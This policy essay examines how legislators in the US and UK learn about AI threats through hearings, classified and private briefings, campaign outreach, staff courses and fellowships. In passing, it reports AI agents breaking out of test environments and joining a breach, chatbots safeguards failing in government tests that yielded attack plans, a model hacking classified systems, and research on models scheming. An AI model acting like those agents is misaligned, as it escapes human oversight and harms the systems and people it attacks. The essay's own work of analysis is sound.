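Two hearings that summer dealt only with Chinese espionage. In June, some witnesses told the House China committee that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others warned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). These committees already understand espionage, which has a known adversary and agencies whose job is to stop it. It also matters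 for AI safety, because a spy who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The House Oversight Committee held a hearing on break-ins by AI agents on 2 December, more than four months after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports a disagreement about how the danger arises. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, said the incidents came from human decisions, because people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. He thought existing law could hold them responsible if they had been careless. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Congress to require pre-release tests for dangerous hacking abilities, incident reports and access for independent evaluators.

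They could both be right. People did make the mistakes at OpenAI, but the government could still have learned of them sooner under a reporting rule. Johnson notes a problem with relying on the main federal hacking law, which requires intent. In many of the cases, nobody had asked the agent to break in. This looks like one of the gaps in existing law that Burlison wanted to identify before considering new rules.

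The Senate Homeland Security Committee is preparing hearings for the new Congress in January 2027. Maggie Hassan, who will chair it, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to test whether people could misuse popular chatbots. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that investigators posing as ordinary users got attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, each in less than 12 hours. Two chatbots produced plans for a bombing with mass casualties, and the other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid with drones or firearms.

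The GAO's tests show that safeguards at four leading companies failed, and senators can ask each company why. To judge how much the chatbots would help a terrorist, which the tests don't show, senators would need to know what the same investigators could have produced in 12 hours with only a search engine. They should also ask for newer tests, because the GAO tested in the spring and the companies have released stronger models since.

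### What members asked, and what they left out

Transcripts of the Senate hearing of July 2023 and a House Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 4 June 2026 give a rough idea of what members want to know. Hendrix (2026) published the House transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. At both hearings, witnesses testified under oath and four members asked questions.

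| What the question was about | Senate, July 2023 | House, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat pathways | 3 | 4 |
| Timing | 0 | 0 |
| Response | 10 | 11 |
| Other matters | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 23 | 20 |

A question put to several witnesses counts once here, as does a question with follow-ups on the same point. The totals exclude invitations to make closing remarks and questions a member asked without waiting for an answer.

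"Threat pathways" covers questions about how AI could lead to harm or who might use it to cause harm. In 2026, for example, Representative Andy Ogles asked how real the threat was of China "flipping switches" in American energy and water systems. "Timing" covers questions about when something might happen. "Response" covers what governments or companies should do about a danger, including who should be liable. "Other matters" includes privacy, surveillance, copyright, pay, company ownership and competition with China.

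Some questions could go in more than one row. A 2023 question about the dangers of openly released models could count as a response question, because the witnesses talked about restricting them. A 2026 question about the leverage China would gain from widespread use of its models could count as a competition question. Another reader might classify five or six questions differently, but no member at either hearing asked a witness when a danger would arrive.

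The witnesses raised timing themselves. In 2023 Amodei repeatedly mentioned a timeframe of two to three years. In 2026 Chris Meserole, who runs the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum, said that new models' hacking abilities matched forecasts from more than a year earlier. He said that policymakers had now been caught by surprise three times, first by ChatGPT, then by the Chinese model DeepSeek, and then by Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but that none of these had surprised the experts.

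Members could have asked him which forecasts he meant and what they predicted for June 2027. His claim needed checking because Mythos Preview had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network years earlier than a simple extension of the institute's November 2025 trend would have suggested.

Loss of control also received little attention in 2026. Two of the 2023 questions were about it, one on countermeasures against superhuman AI and the other on a way to shut systems down. In 2026, Representative Delia Ramirez came closest when she asked who would be responsible if an autonomous security system wrongly shut down part of a city's water supply. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said he didn't know. The question was useful because it revealed a gap that Congress could fill.

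By 4 June, OpenAI staff had noticed the first warning signs of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, but there is no evidence that Meserole knew about those signs. If a member of Congress had asked him whether any developer's agents had escaped a test, he might have said he didn't know. But the question would have been on the record seven weeks before OpenAI announced its part in the breach, and a committee could have sent it to every developer in writing.

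Two hearings are too few to show much about Congress. They involved different chambers, subjects and witnesses, so the smaller number of "other" questions in 2026 doesn't show that members had become more focused. One person can also change the totals substantially. Senator Hawley asked six of the ten "other" questions in 2023, including several about chips, Google's stake in Anthropic and the pay of workers in Kenya.

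Lawmakers' many questions about responses are also partly to be expected, since their job is to write laws. This becomes a problem when they choose a response without asking how the harm would happen or how long they have. For example, a licensing agency that takes three years to set up may be a good response to a danger ten years away, but it would come too late for one expected next summer.

### Do hearings teach legislators anything?

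Political scientists have studied who testifies and what members say more than what members learn. In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Ban, Park and You assembled records of more than 74,000 congressional hearings and 750,000 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that some types of witnesses offered more analysis than others, and that partisan considerations affected how often committees invited outsiders and whom they chose. A committee that has already made a decision can invite witnesses who will support it.

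Members also use hearings to speak to voters. Ju Yeon Park's *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021) scored statements from 12,820 House hearings by how much members were sending a political message instead of seeking information. Members with little power over legislation grandstanded more, as did members of committees on subjects where the president holds most of the power, such as national security. This is discouraging because many AI threats go to those committees.

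Committees also choose what to emphasise after a hearing. At the June 2026 hearing, Guariglia spoke mostly about government surveillance, and another witness, Jack Cable, said only 6% of the 1,500 software flaws Anthropic had disclosed through Mythos had been fixed. The headline of the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI* (2026) was instead about the need for American leadership in AI.

Neither study tested members before and after a hearing, so neither measured how much they learned. Members' later actions provide some evidence of learning. At the July 2023 hearing, Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had introduced a bill because witnesses at two earlier hearings had told senators not to extend social media companies' legal shield to AI. He also asked whether the law should set qualifications for people who test AI, having privately discussed with Amodei the difference between using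 biosecurity experts and using graduate students. He seems to have learned from both the testimony and the conversation.

But Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, read the testimony and stayed to the end. A member who attends only for one five-minute turn would probably learn much less. Staff may learn more than either, because they prepare the questions and read the written answers, but the studies contain little about them.

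### Companies and alarmed experts

Critics can object that committees mostly hear from people with a commercial interest in AI or fears about it. The two Senate hearings of 2023, the House hearing of June 2026 and another planned for 10 December have a total of 14 witnesses. Seven work for companies, two work for industry groups, three are academics and two come from public-interest organisations. At the July 2023 hearing, all three witnesses thought that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and none argued that the others were exaggerating.

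A company's advice to senators can also change with the politics. In 2023 Altman proposed that an agency license powerful AI systems. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, points out that Altman had dropped the idea by his first major hearing of President Trump's second term.

Committees would struggle without these witnesses, though. Amodei could tell senators about biological risks because Anthropic had spent six months studying them with outside specialists. The public record also makes it easier to notice when a witness changes position, and Wildeford used it to compare Altman's two appearances. Sceptics have also been invited to speak, including Ng at the "doomsday" forum, Atkinson at the April roundtable and Chilson at the December hearing.

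This answers the charge of bias better for Congress as a whole than for any one member. A member who attended only the July 2023 hearing heard three versions of the same warning, without the balance that Chilson's appearance provided three years later. Committees could put an alarmed expert and a sceptic on the same panel and ask both what evidence would change their minds.

Committees could also invite witnesses with a wider range of skills. None of the 14 witnesses, including the four invited to discuss readiness, works in emergency management. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* announces the four's hearing, set for 10 December 2026, on frontier AI, risks to encryption and the country's readiness for a major incident. Those due to testify are Rob Lee of Dragos, which protects industrial control systems; Stacy O'Mara of the security company Armadin; Tatyana Bolton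 of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition; and Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

Lee and Bolton should be able to explain how an attack could spread through a power or water utility, and how long its staff could run the plant by hand. Members could also ask all four witnesses who in Washington would decide that an AI incident had become an emergency, and how soon they expect that decision to be needed. If the witnesses can't answer, the subcommittee would have good reason to ask FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security the same questions.

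## Private and classified briefings

Some of those answers may be secret. No government would want to publish how long a city's water pumps can run without their control network, because an attacker could use the figure. Officials give members of Congress such information in classified briefings, which only authorized people may attend. Members and their staff also attend private briefings, which need not contain secrets.

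The value of a briefing depends a good deal on who gives it.

| Who speaks | What they can offer | What they may want | What outsiders can check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | Intelligence and the results of secret tests | A larger budget or less criticism | Almost nothing, unless a member talks |
| AI companies | Knowledge of unreleased models | Sales, lighter rules, action against rivals | Only what the company publishes |
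| Independent experts | Knowledge of the research, sometimes of an investigation | Often a particular policy | Their published work |
| Campaign groups | A clear argument and time to explain it | Support for their proposals | Their materials and list of supporters |

Agencies and companies make the claims that are hardest to check, but they are also the most likely to have something new to say.

### What agencies and companies tell Congress

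On 11 July 2023 about 70 senators attended what Fox News called the first classified meeting on AI between senators and key Pentagon officials. It was one of three senators-only sessions on AI that Chuck Schumer had announced with three colleagues from both parties (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing Historic and Vital All Senators Briefings*). The speakers included the deputy defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the president's science adviser. Schumer called the briefing a "candid, wake up call", according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*.

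The officials discussed how the United States was using AI to keep its military advantage and how adversaries such as China were using it. Senator Eric Schmitt said afterwards that the matter was "very existential because China's playing for keeps". He was talking about military competition, whereas "existential" in debates about AI usually refers to human extinction. Nobody outside the room can tell whether the officials also covered loss of control. A senator who heard only about China would have been better prepared to vote on chip exports, but no better prepared to understand why it matters when an AI agent leaves its test environment.

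On 14 September 2026 Schumer, by then minority leader, asked for another classified briefing for all senators. He wanted senior officials to explain how they were testing powerful AI models, restricting technology transfers to China and preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). It is unclear whether the administration gave the briefing. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still pressing the White House for answers three weeks later.

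An administration can ignore a request from the minority. Even a willing administration may send different officials each time, and their audience may have forgotten the last session. In November, after Democrats had won the Senate, John Hickenlooper suggested a partial remedy in a letter to the two candidates for majority leader. He wrote that the Senate was acting too slowly and should consider a select committee on AI with its own powers and resources (Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026)). The committee's staff could call the same agency back every few months and compare what it said with their notes. Hickenlooper also openly gave a party motive, which was that the committee would help voters see Democrats as the party to trust on AI.

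Companies have been easier for Congress to reach than the White House. OpenAI told Axios that its classified session with House committee staff in April 2026 was one of several it held that week with committees of both chambers, and that it also held one at the White House. Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff on its models' capabilities and their implications for national security.

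The April sessions also touched on a White House memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" efforts to copy American AI models. Copying is a security concern, but it also costs the companies money, so staff had reason to ask for evidence from someone who does not sell AI. Companies can also leave things out, which is a harder problem. OpenAI's many meetings gave it an easy way to tell Congress about the odd behaviour its staff noticed in late May, but there is no public sign that it did so before it announced the Hugging Face breach in July.

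### An hour with three experts

Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing without the companies. Axios' *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (2026) first reported it, a week ahead. Three speakers were to address senators from both parties in private for an hour on 16 September. Common Dreams described them as Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist; Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk; and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the breach of Hugging Face.

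A photograph in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) shows Hinton talking to journalists at the Capitol after briefing the senators. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) called the briefing bipartisan and reported that Tegmark thought Washington was finally taking the risks seriously. It is unclear how many senators came, or which ones.

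Cotra probably had the most to offer a senator who wanted facts. Her employer, METR, had studied the agents' activity while Congress could not get key records from OpenAI, so she could have explained how hundreds of agents came to join an attack. But OpenAI's terms for the study excluded the first signs in May, so she would have had little evidence of her own about who at OpenAI saw them and why nobody acted.

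The session did not obviously change any minds in the Senate. Sanders had announced his bill to ban superintelligence almost two weeks earlier, on 3 September (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). A week after the briefing, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the legislation, which included a new federal agency to oversee advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). A separate group of senators from both parties was already drafting a bill on catastrophic risks, but those talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

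In the week of the briefing, a Republican senator tried to fast-track a bill that would let the government shut down a dangerous AI system, but a single objection from another Republican stopped it. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that Hinton, the briefing's best-known speaker, told CNN the same week that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run. An hour's briefing can't settle whether he is right. But the bill's failure doesn't prove that senators learned nothing, because a senator who listened carefully to Hinton could have come away less keen on it.

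### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a London-based nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, has briefed far more legislators than Sanders did. Most of what is known about its briefings comes from its own staff or people who work with them.

The fullest account is García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Many had shown no particular interest in AI before she wrote to them, and she kept writing until they answered.

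Most of the parliamentarians knew very little about AI. She estimates that 80% to 85% were only somewhat familiar with it, mainly from occasionally using a chatbot for jobs such as drafting a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none. Several parliamentarians said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that they were glad to hear about the risks. They also liked being able to ask "silly questions".

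A briefing lasted about 45 minutes. García Martínez began by handing over a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and let the parliamentarian read the names of the scientists and chief executives who had signed it. She avoided opening with her own claim that AI could cause human extinction, because the listener would ask how, and she felt she lacked the standing to convince them by herself. Then she explained why the signatories were worried. Developers train AI systems instead of programming them, so they don't fully understand how the systems work, and they are now making the systems more autonomous. For evidence she liked to use an Apollo Research study of models' capacity for scheming, or covertly pursuing their own ends. She compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must first show that they are safe. At the end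 she asked for the parliamentarian's public support.

The doubts she heard suggest what an untrained official may get wrong. One staff member said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Others assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people. Some saw little hope of controlling AI when governments had not even cleaned up social media. Some suspected chief executives of exaggerating the danger to attract investors.

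One parliamentarian said that if a company's AI posed an unacceptable risk, the board would stop it: "That is what boards are for!" García Martínez suggests asking in reply whether boards always prevent harm. Since the breach of Hugging Face, a better reply is that a board can't stop something that even the managers in charge have not understood.

By May 2025, one in three of the parliamentarians she met had agreed to support the campaign. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author count 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting, about 48.5% signed.

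That is fast for roughly three full-time advisers. Zero Hour, a British climate campaign that asks for similar commitments, signed up about 45 parliamentarians a year, compared with about 94 a year for ControlAI. But the briefings can't explain every signature. If each of the 160 meetings had been with a different undecided politician, a 48.5% success rate would have produced about 78 supporters, so perhaps a third of the 125 signed for some other reason. Between five and ten signed after emails from the public. Politicians who accept a meeting about the dangers of AI are also likely to be more receptive than those who don't.

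The signatories agreed to less than ControlAI wants. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. It mentions extinction only when reporting what scientists and chief executives have said, and it does not ask for a ban. An MP who wanted only compulsory safety tests could honestly sign it. A letter of September 2026 is a better measure of support for a ban. In it, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the MP Alex Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

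Sobel supports ControlAI's campaign, and its briefings have contributed to other parliamentary work. In March 2026, with ControlAI's help, he drafted an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it by early May, when lgonza and a co-author published their figures.

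In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. This figure could be misread as 100 senators and representatives. According to lgonza, about nine months of American briefings reached 18 members of Congress, plus staff at more than 90 offices. Reaching mostly staff may not reduce threat awareness, because an aide is more likely than a senator to open an email containing a warning. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and several hearings on superintelligence followed.

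None of these numbers measures awareness. García Martínez treats signatures as her most important sign of success, partly because politicians are too polite to tell her that a meeting wasted their time. She also advises against too much technical detail, since a politician who can't repeat an argument won't defend it in public. That is sensible advice for a campaigner, but a peer can remember that "AI is grown, not built" and sign the statement without knowing which of two incident reports should worry the government, or who to call about it. ControlAI could test this by sending a few short reports to everyone it has briefed and to some who declined a briefing.

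### Did Mythos break into "almost all" classified systems?

Secret briefings are hardest to judge when a single alarming sentence becomes public. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all" classified systems, apparently repeating what a security agency had told him. If he meant it literally, this was among the most serious statements any legislator had made about AI.

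Some experts doubted the claim, which is hard to believe if taken literally. Governments generally keep classified networks separate from the internet, so an AI model on a company's servers has no obvious way of reaching them. In public tests, Mythos Preview also succeeded in only three of its ten attempts on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network.

The test result and Warner's statement could still both be right. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of getting through a network's defences on each independent attempt. The chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the model would get into about 97% of such networks within ten attempts, and an agency that let it keep trying could truthfully report that it got into almost everything. In practice the figure could be lower, because a defence that stops the model once may stop it every time.

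Before deciding how frightened to be, someone trained in threat modelling would have wanted to know what the agency actually did. The answers in this table are invented.

| Question | An answer that should cause alarm | An answer that should cause less |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all of how many systems, and who chose them? | 40, chosen at random | Five that the agency already thought were weak |
| Where did the model start? | Outside, with no password | Inside, with an ordinary employee's login |
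| Did it work alone? | Yes, overnight | No, government hackers guided it for weeks |
| What does "broke into" mean? | It took full control | It found flaws that might let someone in |
| How do the agency's own hackers do on the same systems? | They usually fail | They usually succeed |
| Who else could do this, and by when? | Several hostile states, within months | Nobody without inside access |
| What has the agency repaired? | Very little | Every flaw that led to secret files |

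The most important question is whether the AI model started inside or outside the network, and "broke into almost all classified systems" could describe either case. Suppose 20 hostile groups a year try to get into a classified network, and each has a 1% chance of reaching the inside, perhaps by recruiting an employee. Once inside, they take control 30% of the time without the model and 90% of the time with it. Expected successes rise from 20 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.06 a year to 0.18, or from about one every 17 years to one every five or six. This is bad, and the remedy is to vet employees and repair the flaws. If the model could instead get in from outside without any help, expected successes would be 20 × 0.9 = 18 a year, a hundred times the 0.18 above, and the government might have to take the network out of use that week.

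Agencies already employ human hackers to find weaknesses in their own networks, and these hackers often get in. If they already got into most systems, Mythos would be news mainly because it was cheaper and faster. That would still matter a great deal to a government whose enemies can't recruit many skilled hackers. Mythos would also give the agency a good tool for finding flaws before attackers do.

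Warner may have asked all these questions but been unable to repeat the answers. The doubters were judging a secret test from public evidence. A senator in this position could ask the agency to clear two or three facts for release, such as whether the model started inside the network and whether human testers had done as well. Attackers would learn almost nothing from them, but other members would know whether to ask for an urgent briefing.

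In August, Warner's office published a letter from a group of senators to the administration that relied on public evidence, citing the breach of Hugging Face. It also criticised the Commerce Department, which had invoked a rarely used power on 12 June to order Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 model. The senators said the administration's recent actions on access to AI models raised serious concerns about process and transparency, and warned that inconsistent policy could push customers towards Chinese models (Office of Senator Warner (2026)). Their complaint has some force whatever the danger was. When a government restricts a product based on secret evidence, the company's customers and rivals can't tell whether the government has responded to a real threat or a misunderstood test.

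### Lobbying and exaggeration

Many of these briefings are also lobbying. ControlAI ends its briefings by asking for support, and it invites parliamentarians to introduce a bill it has drafted. On the day Tegmark addressed senators, his institute and other groups signed ARI's letter asking Senate leaders for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits. Cotra's employer evaluates AI models, so it might get more work if audits became compulsory. Companies lobby too, and Semafor reported that in September both AI developers and campaign groups were giving Senate staff comments on a draft bill that the public had not seen.

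Campaigners reply that they are open about what they want and that the industry has far more access. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, British government records list at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI, by lgonza's count. At the department responsible for AI, industry had nearly nine meetings for every one with anyone else. As lgonza and the co-author acknowledge, the comparison is not quite fair because ControlAI chose to approach ordinary parliamentarians rather than ministers. The two also belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. Still, a gap this large makes it hard to argue that campaigners are preventing companies from being heard in Whitehall, though it has no bearing on whether the campaigners' claims are true.

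The suspicion of exaggeration is harder to answer. Campaigners may be more likely to win a legislator's signature by raising alarm than by saying that the evidence is mixed. Agencies may get more money if they overstate a threat, and they will face an inquiry if they understate one that materialises. Usually no rival expert is in the room to object. The Senate's closed forum on "doomsday scenarios" in 2023 did include one, Omaar (2023) of the technology think tank ITIF, who began her written statement with a section on "fears about god-like AI".

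García Martínez answers that many of those who warn of extinction have nothing to gain from doing so. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and some employees of AI companies were willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars to criticise them in public. This is a good reply to the charge that the warnings are a sales pitch, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that sincere people have misjudged the risk, and neither does a list of famous signatories. A parliamentarian who reads the list learns that many experts are worried, which is worth knowing, but not how likely they think the danger is or when they expect it.

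Fellowships that place AI advisers in government can train officials, but their philanthropic funding has caused a separate dispute in Washington. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying for AI advisers to work in congressional offices and federal agencies, largely with funds from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics said the money drew Congress's attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also noted Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which could gain from a licensing system that smaller competitors could not afford. Horizon said it took no policy positions and that its fellows worked for the offices that hosted them.

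The critics' point about attention is reasonable even if every fellow is scrupulous, because an office with one AI adviser will tend to work on what that adviser knows best. The argument about licensing has weakened now that OpenAI's chief executive no longer asks for licensing. An office that refused outside help would probably rely on whoever visited most often, which in London at least means the companies, so refusing would not make it neutral.

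Some outside briefers come to discuss topics other than AI's dangers. *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026) describes short talks that researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gave British parliamentarians in July 2026 on how the country could secure its own access to the most advanced AI. An MP who heard from both these researchers and ControlAI in the same month would have had one informed group telling her, in effect, to get access to frontier AI and another telling her to stop companies from developing it much further. She would have had to ask each group what it expected to happen, and by when.

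Legislators' offices could routinely ask every briefer, from a spy agency to a campaign group, for a one-page statement of who pays them, what they think will happen and by what date, how likely it is, and what would show that they were wrong. The same staff could reread the page a year later, keeping it in a secure room if it is classified. Briefers who kept overstating the danger or insisting there was none would gradually lose their audience.

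## Training, fellowships and permanent posts

Someone who briefs a congressional office on AI may have to start again two years later, because aides leave for better-paid jobs and members switch committees. When the majority changes, as it will in the Senate in January 2027, every committee gets a new chair. If 40 aides attend a briefing and a quarter of those remaining leave each year, only about 17 will be left after three years, and some of them will have moved to other policy areas.

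Those who stay will have outdated knowledge. An aide briefed on AI's hacking abilities in November 2025 would have been badly out of date by April 2026, when Mythos Preview beat the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network. But what an aide learned in 2024 about why self-accelerating AI research is dangerous is still useful, though the aide probably needs a new list of contacts.

The table compares ways of keeping such knowledge in government. The last three rows are proposals.

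| Method | Whom it reaches | Cost | Which of the three skills it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course for federal staff | Thousands of people a year | Little per person | Basic risks and future trends |
| Three-day course for congressional aides | 24 to 32 people a year from 2022 to 2024 | Three days of each aide's time, plus travel | A little about threats |
| Fellowship | One office per fellow | About $130,000 a year per fellow | Whatever the fellow already knows |
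| Technology office for Congress | Any member who asks | $6 million at the latest request | Forecasting, perhaps threat modelling |
| AI emergency preparedness office | The president, agencies and Congress | No published estimate | All three |
| Weekly AI risks council | One senior White House official | A few hours of its members' time each week | Mostly threat modelling |

### What the courses teach

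The U.S. *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), or AI Training Act, requires a yearly AI course for federal staff who buy, test or manage systems. Agency heads can add other employees, so FEMA could enrol its emergency planners. The Defense Department and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons are exempt.

The act lists six topics. Two cover how AI works, and a third covers how it can benefit the government. The next two are risks, "including discrimination and risks to privacy", and ways to reduce them. The last is future trends, including those for national security. An instructor could cover loss of control under risks and forecasting under trends, but the act doesn't require either, and emergency planning is not on the list.

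In the autumn of 2024, more than 14,000 people from nearly 200 government organisations registered for 21 training sessions, according to *Empowering responsible AI* (2024) from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing. Staff could choose a track on buying AI, on leadership and policy, or on the technology. Participants gave the course an average satisfaction rating of 92%. The law requires officials to measure participation and collect feedback, but not to test whether participants learned to recognise dangers.

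It also requires an update only every two years. At the pace the UK institute estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete would double about five times between updates. Representative Nancy Mace introduced a bill in June 2025 that would extend the course to managers and to data and technology staff, but congress.wiki's *AI Training Extension Act of 2025* shows no progress since then.

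Agencies also train people to use AI in their own work. Novelly (2026) reported in *AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline* that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images, is beginning to expect AI and data management skills from all its staff. This may help an analyst notice when a model gives a strange answer, but someone can use AI every day without considering what it might do outside a test.

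Britain's AI Security Institute has trained more than 400 civil servants in what the most advanced models can do, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. That is fewer than one in a thousand, though most civil servants don't need the training. The institute tests new models itself, so its trainers should be able to update their material within weeks. However, Peter Wallich, who developed the training with a colleague, has since left for a nonprofit. He told GovInsider that rigid promotion rules frustrate specialists and that slow security clearance can keep out experts who have not lived in Britain for long.

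Congressional aides can attend a three-day AI course at Stanford University. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* lists 24 participants in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 26 in 2024, split almost evenly between the parties. Congress has more than 10,000 staff in members' offices and committees, so the course can reach only a small share of them.

Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 15 sessions from 10 to 12 August. Judging by their titles, five covered how AI works or what it needs, such as data, chips and electricity. Four covered its uses in fields such as health care and education, and four covered governance, business and law. Only two, on reducing risk and on national security, were mainly about danger, and they took up 2.5 of the 15.5 hours. The national security session was subtitled "Strategic Competition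 Lessons for the US".

None of the session titles mentioned forecasting or emergency planning. The course began three weeks after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, so a speaker on AI agents very likely discussed it. Still, an aide who attended every session would probably have learned a lot about chips but little about whom to contact in an emergency.

The organisers could easily improve these courses by adding the short forecasting training that IARPA's volunteers took and an hour of practice at picking out real warnings from a set of incident reports. They could also test the aides again six months later to see who still remembered the material. Threat modelling takes much longer to learn, which is one reason to place specialists in offices.

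### Fellows

TechCongress, a nonprofit, places technologists in congressional offices and committees as policy advisers. By its own count, it has placed nearly 140 since 2015. Its 2026 fellows began with an orientation on how Congress works. According to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, nine of the 15 work on AI in some form. Their subjects include energy, jobs, surveillance and competition with China. One, in Senator Eric Schmitt's office, covers AI for national security. None of the descriptions mentions forecasting AI or planning for an AI emergency, though a fellow who covers AI governance may well do some of that work.

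When a fellowship ends, the office loses the fellow's knowledge unless it hires them. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of the program's first 130 fellows (about 27%) became full-time congressional staff. Others may have gone to agencies or companies, where their knowledge of Congress could still be useful, but the offices they left had to find someone new.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people in federal agencies and think tanks as well as Congress. Fellows get one or two years of funding, policy training and help finding a host, according to a Rutgers listing. The programme has more than 100 fellows and alumni (Binghamton University, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, 2026). It covers biotechnology as well as AI, so some fellows should be able to assess a claim about AI and biological weapons better than a software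 engineer could.

Hosts get this help almost free. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay fellows' salaries, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. By the article's count, nine Horizon fellows were in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon's funding has been controversial, but its congressional placements don't obviously favour the party that is keener on regulation.

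Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists pay of $113,000 a year, plus $15,000 for health care and $3,000 for professional development, for a total of $131,000 before moving costs. If a programme with these costs kept 27% of its fellows in Congress, as TechCongress has, a donor would spend almost $500,000 on one-year fellowships for each person who stayed. This may still be good value, because the donor would also be paying for a year's work from everyone who left. But an office that wants to keep its knowledge of AI for a decade can't rely on a series of one-year fellows.

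### A caucus and an office for Congress

The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which began on 19 November 2026, gives members somewhere to keep learning when they change committees. It has 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans, and three co-chairs: the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026) lists five tasks:

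- promoting AI safety legislation
- bringing in developers, experts and officials to brief members and staff after a serious incident
- keeping offices informed and putting them in touch with outside experts
- raising public awareness
- helping to shape Congress's AI agenda, including through members who don't sit on the relevant committees

The briefings after incidents are the most useful idea for threat awareness. In July 2026, members had no regular meeting where they could ask why a breach at one AI company mattered to the rest of the country. The caucus could now arrange a briefing within days, though companies could decline to attend because only committees can subpoena them.

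An older group, the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, has the broader mission of informing policymakers about AI's effects and helping Americans benefit from it. Three of its four chairs have joined the new caucus, whose members disagree about remedies. Greg Casar, with Bernie Sanders, has proposed a ban on superintelligence, while Whitesides wants "smart, targeted solutions".

The caucus is not a permanent body. House caucuses have no budget or staff of their own and must register again in each new Congress, which this one has to do less than two months after it began. A few aides who also have other work will hold its knowledge.

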